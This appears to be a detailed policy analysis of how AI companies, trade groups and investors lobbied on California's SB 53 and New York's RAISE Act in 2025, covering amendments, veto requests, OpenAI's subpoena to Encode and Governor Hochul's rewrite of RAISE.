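OpenAI made its case directly to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), recommended that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name.

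OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code. It had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for capabilities that matter to national security. OpenAI would therefore have complied with California's law under its own proposal without doing anything more.

The exemption would have removed most of what SB 53 was meant to add. According to Transformer, the EU code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model reports but not to publish them in full, whereas publication was the core of Wiener's bill. Lehane also did not say what a federal agreement had to contain, so a company could have qualified with a testing agreement that included no public safety plan or whistleblower protections.

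OpenAI reasonably argued that if a company already files a safety plan with the EU, writing a second one in a different format for California adds cost without necessarily improving safety. Lehane also argued, correctly, that federal agencies can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise, while a state cannot, but SB 53 did not require California to test models.

The letter also urged the state to exempt smaller developers and not to drive them away with a liability regime. The July text already exempted companies below $100 million in revenue and created no new liability for harm. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which it said had made housing much harder to build. It also said Chinese developers would ignore state laws and benefit from any confusion among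 their American competitors.

In 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon had told Wiener that frontier safety belonged with federal agencies. A year later, OpenAI accepted that California might have its own requirements and offered to be the first to sign a "California Approach". This position was nominally softer, but federal or European arrangements would still have governed OpenAI, and California's rules would have applied only to companies that had signed neither. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it claimed to prefer. He suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

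Wiener gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports, but only if that standard is at least as strict as California's.

### What the opponents won

On August 27, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill two days later, and further changes followed until September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had strengthened the bill in July, now listed 13 ways in which it had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". These are the most important, along with one change that widened the bill:

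| Provision | Text of July 17 | Text of September 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Smaller developers above the computing threshold | No duties | Basic report on each model; incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
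| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

The loss of the audits probably mattered most. Without them, the state has to rely on a company's own reports, and on insiders, to learn that the company has broken its published plan. Wiener then cut the number of insiders the law protects. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that dozens of lines changed between September 2 and 5. The newspaper overstated the problem when it described employees as unprotected before harm occurs, because the law covers a safety employee who reasonably believes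 that a catastrophic danger lies ahead. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team or a contractor hired to attack the model in tests.

Nobody has published a record of who requested each change. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that he had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but they would not name everyone involved. The Senate Rules Committee withheld its records of direct communications with Wiener's office. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, linked to a Politico report whose headline described apparent input from OpenAI and others.

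Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over whistleblowers who might reveal trade secrets or cause bad publicity. Gandhi defended the compromise, but two other early supporters, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted it.

Some changes to the bill matched objections in an August 21 letter from the Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2025), which opposed it. BSA considered outside audits premature because the profession had no agreed standards, and Wiener removed them. It objected that a clerical error giving an employee access to model weights would count as a safety incident, and he limited such incidents to those causing death or injury. BSA also objected to counting a model as dangerous if it could "assist in" a cyberattack, and the September text covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human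 oversight.

Wiener kept the 15-day reporting deadline, which BSA called unreasonable, and the requirement to publish a safety plan, which BSA feared could become a roadmap for attackers. Changes to audits or deadlines would not have addressed BSA's broadest complaint, that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses.

### Who had moved by September

The committee's September 11 register lists each group's formal position but does not always give its reasons. The table compares these positions with the same groups' positions on SB 1047 and adds their public statements.

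| Organization | On SB 1047 in 2024 | On SB 53 in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not in the register; asked Newsom for another way to comply |
| Meta | Critical | Not in the register; called the law a positive step after signing |
| Google | Critical | Not in the register |
| Microsoft | Position unclear | Not in the register |
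| xAI | Musk favored passing it | Not in the register |
| CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Asked for a veto | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not in the register; published an essay against other state bills |
| NVCA | Asked for a veto | Not in the register |

The Consumer Technology Association, which represents the electronics industry, also opposed SB 53, as did BSA and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, opposed the bill unless it was amended.

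The trade associations softened their positions mostly before Wiener made his concessions. CalChamber had demanded a veto of SB 1047 in 2024 but was already asking for amendments to SB 53 by July 2025, when the bill still contained audits. Its formal position did not change again after Wiener dropped the audits and cut the top penalty by 90 percent. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill before and after the concessions. This suggests that the switch from liability to transparency softened the opposition more than the later cuts did.

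The coalition also shrank. Of the fourteen organizations that signed CalChamber's 2024 veto request, nine, including NVCA, do not appear in the SB 53 register. Some of these groups may only have left the work to others, but the bill clearly drew less organized resistance. Transformer reported that industry lobbying was quieter than the year before and took place mostly in Wiener's office, where lobbyists complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

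Some entries in the register may have been out of date, as the committee warned. But CalChamber's joint letter with CCIA and TechNet discusses the September 5 text, so CalChamber's position was not out of date.

### CalChamber asks for amendments instead of a veto

In its 2024 veto request, CalChamber said that SB 1047 "missed the mark entirely" and called the bill's customer-identification rules "industry-killing". In early 2025, CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) still argued that AI safety was a global issue "warranting federal solutions".

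The joint letter of September 2025 is far more polite. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet told Wiener that they shared his goal and that recent amendments had brought "meaningful improvements". The long extract that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed contains no claim that the federal government alone should act. Besides the 60 days to correct violations, the associations wanted:

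- a focus on how risky a model is instead of how large its developer is;
- a statement that a developer's duties end when an unrelated party substantially modifies its model;
- an end to quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and no duty to justify redactions;
- no special whistleblower law for a single industry;
- more time to investigate incidents, and penalties only for material failures.

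Nearly all of these objections are to the bill's terms. Granting the request about modified models, for example, would have taken one sentence and addressed a concern that open-model developers had raised since 2024. The whistleblower objection goes further, because accepting it would have removed one of the bill's two original parts. The associations also said that a one-off standard for AI "sets a poor precedent", meaning a precedent for employment law in other industries, not for AI safety laws in other states.

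Even so, CalChamber was slow to accept a bill close to what it had once offered to support. In its 2024 veto request, it had named the White House's voluntary safety commitments as one model for a California bill, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Unlike SB 53, voluntary commitments carry no fines. But if CalChamber's offer was sincere, its disagreement with SB 53 by September was about enforcement and detail rather than whether California should act.

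### Opposite complaints about small developers

The associations' first demand conflicted with what Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI were saying about start-ups. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 left out small companies that might build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They could cite Newsom's working group, which had advised against thresholds based only on a developer's size. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws do the most harm to small companies, which have no compliance staff.

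A revenue threshold cannot satisfy both growing companies and CalChamber. When Wiener raised it from $100 million to $500 million, he made the bill easier on growing companies but gave CalChamber more reason to complain. If he had removed it, as a focus on model risk alone would suggest, start-ups training large models would have faced all of the bill's duties.

Wiener compromised by putting light duties on smaller frontier developers and heavier ones on large companies. The joint letter was therefore wrong to describe the bill as covering frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

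DeepSeek is also an awkward example to use against the revenue threshold, because a company that builds a dangerous model with little computing power may never reach 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then not cover it, whatever its revenue.

The conflict means that the industry never presented Wiener with a single set of amendments that would have ended its opposition. It does not show that either CalChamber or Andreessen Horowitz was insincere. They have different members and investments, and Newsom himself had worried about small models in his veto message.

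### Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument

On September 2, Andreessen Horowitz published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), its fullest argument of the year against state regulation of AI development. The essay criticized New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. It did not name SB 53, so it is evidence of the firm's general view of state AI laws, not a formal position on Wiener's bill.

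Ramaswamy had made the Commerce Clause argument in the firm's 2024 letter about SB 1047. This time the authors dealt at length with the main obstacle to that argument, the Supreme Court's pork decision. They noted that California won that case partly because farmers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. Some could also pass the cost on to customers.

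Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers lack these choices. Nobody can keep a freely downloadable model out of one state. A developer cannot write a safety plan only for its New York operations, because it trains one model for everyone. Many AI products are free, so developers have no price to raise. On the other side of the legal balance, they argued that the benefits to residents were small because the laws mostly required paperwork.

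The point about downloadable models is the strongest, since their developers cannot choose where people use them. The point about free products is weaker, and the paper conceded that a judge might treat giving a product away as a business preference that the Constitution does not protect. The paper also contradicted itself about the benefits of RAISE. It said the bill lacked "a single provision" strengthening protection against unsafe AI, but it had already quoted the bill's duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it later objected that the bill could block the release of a model.

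Little of this applies to SB 53 as amended. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to write a safety framework, and one below the computing threshold has no duties at all. The companies that carry the main burden already publish much of what the law requires. A large developer could still object that California was compelling it to disclose decisions made in another state. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Wiener on a podcast he co-hosted with Kevin Frazier that he doubted the dormant Commerce Clause limits such laws, and that he and Frazier had disagreed about it. Wiener answered that a company doing business in California has to follow rules that protect Californians.

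### Anthropic's endorsement and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, the first major developer to do so. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that requiring disclosure from all leading developers would prevent any of them from gaining a competitive advantage by saying less. Several already published safety policies voluntarily, but Anthropic feared they would cut back under commercial pressure.

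Anthropic had changed its position too. In 2024, Amodei had warned that transparency alone would be too weak, and Anthropic had wanted companies to be liable for poor safety plans. SB 53 adds fines for companies that break their own plans, but not that liability.

Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. This is an odd description of the bill Newsom vetoed, which let developers design their own tests, although it did mandate audits and a shutdown capability. Amodei also said SB 53 could go further. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Wiener had just removed the Attorney General's power to update the bill's coverage.

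Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote, without naming a company, that "protectionist impulses" might lead some groups to push for laws that make models harder to develop. In October, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article.

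The accusation has some basis. Anthropic helped draft the bill, and the committee had cited Anthropic's proposal when it set the first revenue threshold. The law also requires what Anthropic was already doing, so Anthropic has less to change than a rival with weaker practices.

The usual form of the capture theory nevertheless fits SB 53 badly, because the bill's main duties spare small companies. They fall on Anthropic itself and on OpenAI, Google and Meta, for which writing and publishing a safety plan is a trivial expense. Anthropic endorsed the bill after Wiener had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and it praised the exemption for start-ups, which a company trying to burden them would have had reason to fight. More than a month before Sacks's accusation, Amodei had told KQED that the company did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

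### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the amended text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

Meta then offered its first clear praise. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted a spokesperson calling the law "a positive step" towards balanced AI regulation. Meta's policy staff had called SB 1047 hard to fix in 2024, so the company's tone had changed. But a company risks nothing by praising a law on the day the governor signs it, and Meta had not endorsed the bill while legislators were still deciding. KQED wrote that other AI developers "got behind" Wiener's effort this time, but Meta was the only one it quoted besides Anthropic.

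There is less evidence on Google, Microsoft and xAI. None of them appears in the September register or among the companies KQED quoted at the signing. Microsoft is a member of BSA, which opposed the bill, but Microsoft may not have shared that position. xAI's absence is the most surprising, because Musk endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 required much less of xAI.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group neither celebrated nor attacked the law. Its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, promised to keep working with the governor and legislators so that new laws would not impose "undue burdens" on innovative companies.

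### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

On October 10, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of having tried to intimidate supporters of SB 53 while the Legislature was still debating it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Encode had three full-time employees at the time. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime in August with a subpoena demanding documents. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had issued two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally.

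OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk over the company's nonprofit mission and planned restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the case as a pretext. He thought OpenAI might have had a good-faith reason to ask Encode about Musk, but not to demand Calvin's private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said he had waited to speak publicly until Newsom signed the bill so that the dispute would not overshadow it.

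OpenAI's Jason Kwon gave a different account. He wrote that Encode had involved itself in active litigation without fully disclosing who funded it, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He called subpoenas a routine step and said deputies often work part-time delivering them. He said the delivery firm had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon also said OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

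Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces them in full. Most concern Musk, Meta, Encode's funding or a bid for OpenAI, which fits Kwon's explanation. The seventh does not fit it well, because OpenAI asked for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including but not limited to any involving Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad wording and narrow it in negotiation. That is common practice, but it does not explain why a search for Musk's influence needed Encode's other correspondence about a state bill. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53.

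None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten Encode out of supporting the bill. The company was fighting a real lawsuit against a wealthy rival, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another nonprofit critical of OpenAI, received a similar subpoena that did not mention SB 53. But whatever OpenAI intended, the demand was broad enough to pressure a tiny organization, and some OpenAI employees disliked it. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53.

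Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 matches the official register, but it omits the August letter, which proposed terms that would have excused OpenAI from the bill's requirements, and the formal opposition of BSA, whose members include OpenAI. Lehane later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing state and federal standards. Calvin, who had worked on the bill throughout, said he laughed out loud when he read this.

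## March to December 2025: the fight over New York's RAISE Act

The industry fought New York's RAISE Act far more publicly than it fought SB 53. Opponents bought advertisements, texted residents and asked Governor Hochul for a veto, whereas on SB 53 the industry had lobbied mostly in Wiener's office in Sacramento. Opponents of the RAISE Act also had more time, because the Legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Hochul did not sign it until December 19.

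State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, and Assembly Member Alex Bores led the effort in the Assembly. Bores showed the leading AI companies early drafts from the fall of 2024 and December 2024. He told Transformer that some groups offered "very substantive engagement", while others, particularly venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest edits and later spent heavily against the bill.

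This is only Bores's account, and he named no firm. But Wiener had made the same complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that those two firms were backing the push for a veto. Declining to comment on the bill does not by itself show bad faith, since an investor who thinks states should not regulate AI development has little reason to suggest edits to it.

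### What legislators removed before the vote

The March text was closer to SB 1047 than the version that passed was. As printed by the New York State Senate, it required yearly outside audits, protected employees who reported dangers, and voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers. Fines could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, or 15 percent for later violations.

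By June, legislators had dropped the audits, the employee protections and the contract rule, and had replaced the percentage-based penalties with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. The change favored the biggest developers. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing would have faced a maximum penalty of $50 million for a first violation under the March text and $10 million under the June text. For a company just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum doubled from about $5 million to $10 million.

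Opponents' letters therefore need checking against the right version of the bill. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter of May 12, which Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA, BSA and others also signed. The signers objected to the yearly audits, which the bill still contained. But they also wrote that the bill might require approval before a developer could release a model, which neither version did. They said fines depended partly on a company's headcount, but the only per-employee penalty was up to $10,000 for each worker a company retaliated against.

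The signers complained that New York would regulate developers with no direct business ties to the state. The March text had no clause limiting its reach. The June text applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but that includes nearly every popular model. The signers also wanted the state to regulate particular misuses of AI instead of the underlying models, and they warned of "a precedent that could significantly chill innovation nationwide".

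### Open models and other people's misuse

On June 10, two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill would act as a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It repeated an argument open developers had made against SB 1047, that they would withhold their models because they could not control the misuse the bill required them to prevent. It added that some developers might bar New York companies from using their models.

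This was a serious objection to terms that SB 53 never contained. The June text banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "release" included letting others copy or modify it. Developers also had to test whether modifications could make the model more dangerous. If users could easily strip out the safeguards, an open developer might have been unable to lawfully release a sufficiently capable model. Supporters could reasonably answer that the state should stop the release of a freely downloadable model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The two sides disagree partly about how close open models are to having that capability.

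But the AI Alliance overstated the liability. Under the June text, harm done by someone else counted against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it. The AI Alliance called such concepts untested. Few courts have applied them to AI models, but courts have long applied very similar ones in negligence cases.

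In its letter, the AI Alliance also dismissed the published safety protocol as "busy work" and called the computing threshold arbitrary, since smaller models were already competing with the largest. These complaints would have applied just as well to SB 53, which also requires a published plan and uses the same threshold.

### The veto requests

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on June 12, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Calls for a veto followed within days. Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups and that legislators had rushed it, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, though Transformer pointed out that it had first covered the bill in January. Chamber of Progress also argued in a letter to Hochul that the bill lacked a clear rationale, a concrete public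 benefit and any urgency. The same argument could have been made against SB 53, since it concerns whether to regulate frontier models at all.

NetChoice made a more specific objection in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), complaining that developers could not know what the state would consider an "unreasonable risk" or "reasonable protections". Both phrases were in the bill, and the maximum penalties made their meaning important. The attorney general could have enforced the release ban against a developer even if the model had passed the developer's tests. Bores later described the ban more narrowly, as covering models that a company's own tests had found too dangerous. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who was not lobbying for the industry, also told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

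Hedger also raised a free speech objection that would apply to any bill requiring developers to publish a safety plan. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court covering California treated a duty to give opinions on a website's potential harms as compelled speech. He argued that requiring developers to describe how to "reduce the risk of critical harm" raised the same problem. If he was right, SB 53's core duty would be open to the same challenge, and more directly, because that court's decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York.

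CCIA (2025) asked for a veto on June 17, the same day as NetChoice. It objected mainly that developers would be held responsible for uses they could not control while losing the legal protections they relied on to manage that risk. The complaint about lost protections appears to refer to a clause on contracts in the March text, which legislators had already deleted. The June text instead expressly let a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

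Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, criticized the bill more mildly. It said on June 18 that the legislation "misses the mark" and would burden start-ups, but that the group supported regulation built on safety, transparency and accountability (Tech:NYC, 2025).

### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opened its campaign in June with a memo to legislators. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported that the network planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. In the memo, the network attacked RAISE together with two other AI bills, and its worst-case scenarios included teachers and domestic violence services facing legal trouble for using AI. RAISE could not have caused that, because it put duties on large developers and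 none on the people using their models.

The network spent more than it had first announced, including the $250,000 and more in lobbying contracts that Transformer found. In one of them, the firm J Strategies offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters, online petitions and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills:

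- Almost $60,000 went on Google advertisements about RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June.
- Between $57,000 and $70,000 went on Facebook advertisements from June to early August, which appeared about 2 million times. Some gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

It also advertised on X, which does not publish spending figures, and sent text messages to New Yorkers, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. From November 23, the AI Alliance ran its own advertisements under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000. The AI Alliance's members include New York University and Cornell. Field asked several member universities whether they knew about the campaign, but none commented before publication.

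These are small sums for the companies and investors involved, but Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying this intense since his fight with social media companies two years earlier. The campaign mainly targeted Hochul, the only person opponents needed to persuade. Legislators had passed the bill easily, and 73 of the 79 letters they had received about it were in favor, according to a count by the San Francisco Public Press.

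#### Would the bill have covered start-ups?

The American Innovators Network mainly claimed that RAISE would crush small companies. It said on its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, that the $100 million threshold included all of a company's research over its entire life, so "every startup will eventually be covered".

This is true only in that the threshold added up spending over several models. The text that the New York State Senate printed in June counted only the computing cost of final training runs, and only for frontier models, which normally had to cost more than $100 million each. A start-up that spent $200 million training ten ordinary models at $20 million each would have had no duties under the bill. The network's description of research costs fits the March text somewhat better, because that version counted computing "used in training a model" and did not mention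 a final run.

The page also included a warning that the bill covered distilled models costing just $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the developer had no duties until its total computing costs passed $100 million. A start-up with only one distilled model, costing $6 million, would have been far below that threshold.

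The network also predicted that more organizations would reach the threshold as training became more efficient, but cheaper training makes a fixed dollar threshold harder to reach. It argued that compliance would impose crushing costs, but also that many developers already followed safety procedures like those in the bill. A new developer without such procedures could have faced those costs, but only if it could spend $100 million on computing.

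The AI Alliance made a better argument, that start-ups might lose access to open models. The network also raised open-source development in its memo, but its campaign page relied mostly on the claim that the bill itself would regulate small companies. Anjney Midha, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had also campaigned against SB 1047, called RAISE "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill", according to AiNews.

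### What the largest developers said

OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment when the bill passed (Zeff, 2025, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*). Anthropic had no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". Clark also objected to the 72-hour reporting deadline, possible multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations, and the lack of a clear chance to fix a weak safety plan before the state enforced the law.

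Bores replied that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on final training runs. He said that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. The bill's text supports Bores on fines, because it tied the amount to the severity of the violation. Clark had a better case on incidents. Those that developers had to report included any unauthorized use of a frontier model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and a developer might struggle to judge that within three days.

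Clark's complaints were nearly all about the bill's terms, and Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with them. In September it endorsed SB 53, which had a 15-day deadline, lower fines and lighter duties for companies with little revenue.

Google and Meta lobbied on the bill but said little about it publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like RAISE. The spending shows that they were interested in the bill, but not what they asked for. Both have belonged to CCIA and NetChoice, which wanted a veto. Microsoft and OpenAI are members of BSA, which signed the May letter, but they may not have agreed with all of it.

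### The European code

Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In an August 21 joint statement with fellow sponsor Bores, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, Gounardes (2025) argued that developers could therefore plainly meet duties like those in RAISE, and that claims to the contrary had always been "a lie".

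Lehane had already given the best answer ten days earlier, in OpenAI's letter to Newsom. A company can find a duty feasible and still object to meeting it twice, especially when the second enforcer has its own view of what counts as an unreasonable risk. The signatures were also less voluntary than the sponsors implied, because developers that sell in Europe have to comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the code, and signing is a convenient way to show compliance.

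Hedger answered differently, arguing that European regulation had held back growth and New York should not copy it, but he gave no evidence for this in his letter. Neither answer successfully defends the AI Alliance's claim that the bill's obligations were "unworkable", at least when it comes to writing a safety plan. The European code offers little evidence about whether New York's release ban was wise.

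Bores made a similar argument from New York's own history in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He pointed to the state's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and its 2019 data security law. Both made companies run security programs and document them, and Wall Street did not leave. This is good evidence that companies will tolerate planning and reporting duties to stay in a large market. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate a ban on releasing a product, which Bores did not claim those laws contained.

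### A cautious legal memo

On December 2, shortly before the bill went to Hochul, the law firm Arnold & Porter gave the American Innovators Network a memo on the dormant Commerce Clause. The memo, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not discuss RAISE by name and is much more careful than the network's advertising.

The lawyers advised that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. A state law is more vulnerable if it reaches development or testing elsewhere, especially if that work has little effect inside the state. A challenger arguing that a law burdens interstate trade would also need to show more than high compliance costs. That argument is most likely to succeed against a law that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or making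 a separate version of its product. The lawyers thought it was relatively unlikely to succeed if a developer can block users by location.

OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle block New Yorkers from using a model, but would lose a valuable market. A developer of downloadable models could not block them, and RAISE applied to models "operating" in New York even if their developers had never offered them there. Open developers therefore had the stronger constitutional case, but the lawyers had the same doubt about products that companies give away that Perault and Ramaswamy had conceded in September. The rewritten law still covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, so this argument survived Hochul's changes.

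### Hochul's rewrite

In New York, a governor can make her signature conditional on "chapter amendments", changes that legislators promise to pass the following year. On December 9, Hochul sent back the bill with proposed chapter amendments that crossed out its entire text and replaced it with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky, who broke the story in Transformer, quoted a source who summed up Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it".

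Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups wanted RAISE to follow SB 53 more closely. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC wanted this too. But Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's changes went beyond Tech:NYC's requests, since the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's.

Hochul's motives are harder to establish. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores had also co-hosted one, which raised nearly $250,000. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a new super PAC attacking Bores had scared her. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without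 adequate specificity". NetChoice had made much the same complaint in June, and the complaint had some basis in the bill's text. Newsom had also given her a ready-made alternative by signing SB 53 in September. Lobbying probably mattered, but no public evidence separates its effect from these other reasons.

The sponsors had little leverage because Hochul could veto the bill, but they won some changes during ten days of talks. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they restored the 72-hour deadline in place of California's 15 days, and made it apply when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety plans would have to describe in "detail" how a developer handles risks, whereas Hochul's draft required only a description of how it approached them. The sponsors also won a new oversight office in the state's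 Department of Financial Services.

They lost the release ban, the computing-cost threshold, and most of the early warnings that the original incident rules were meant to provide, including reports of stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. Gounardes's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that his office had written the rule on theft to close a loophole in California's approach, but the rewrite reopened that loophole.

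One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping the distillation clause "let China off the hook", since the sponsors had written it with DeepSeek in mind. That was an exaggeration, because the clause by itself would not have covered a developer, Chinese or American, that had spent less than $100 million on frontier models.

Another source saw little difference between Hochul's first draft and a veto, because large developers already had to follow SB 53 in California. The final deal went further than the draft, with a shorter deadline and a second attorney general who could enforce the rules. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on the California approach and that he would try to strengthen the law in future.

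### Which objections the rewrite met

The table compares the main objections with the text that legislators passed in June, with SB 53 and with the final deal.

| Objection | Who raised it | In RAISE as passed? | In SB 53? | After the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly outside audits | Joint letter of May 12 | No, already removed | No | None |
| Ban on shifting liability by contract | CCIA | No, already removed | No | None |
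| Release ban and required safeguards | NetChoice, AI Alliance | Yes | No | Removed |
| High fines | Clark of Anthropic | Yes, up to $30 million | No, $1 million | Up to $3 million |
| 72 hours to report broadly defined incidents | Clark of Anthropic | Yes | No, 15 days and fewer events | 72 hours, but fewer events |
| Full duties for companies with little revenue | American Innovators Network | Yes, above $100 million in computing costs | No | Removed |
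| Computing threshold | AI Alliance | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Published safety plan | NetChoice, AI Alliance | Yes | Yes | Kept |
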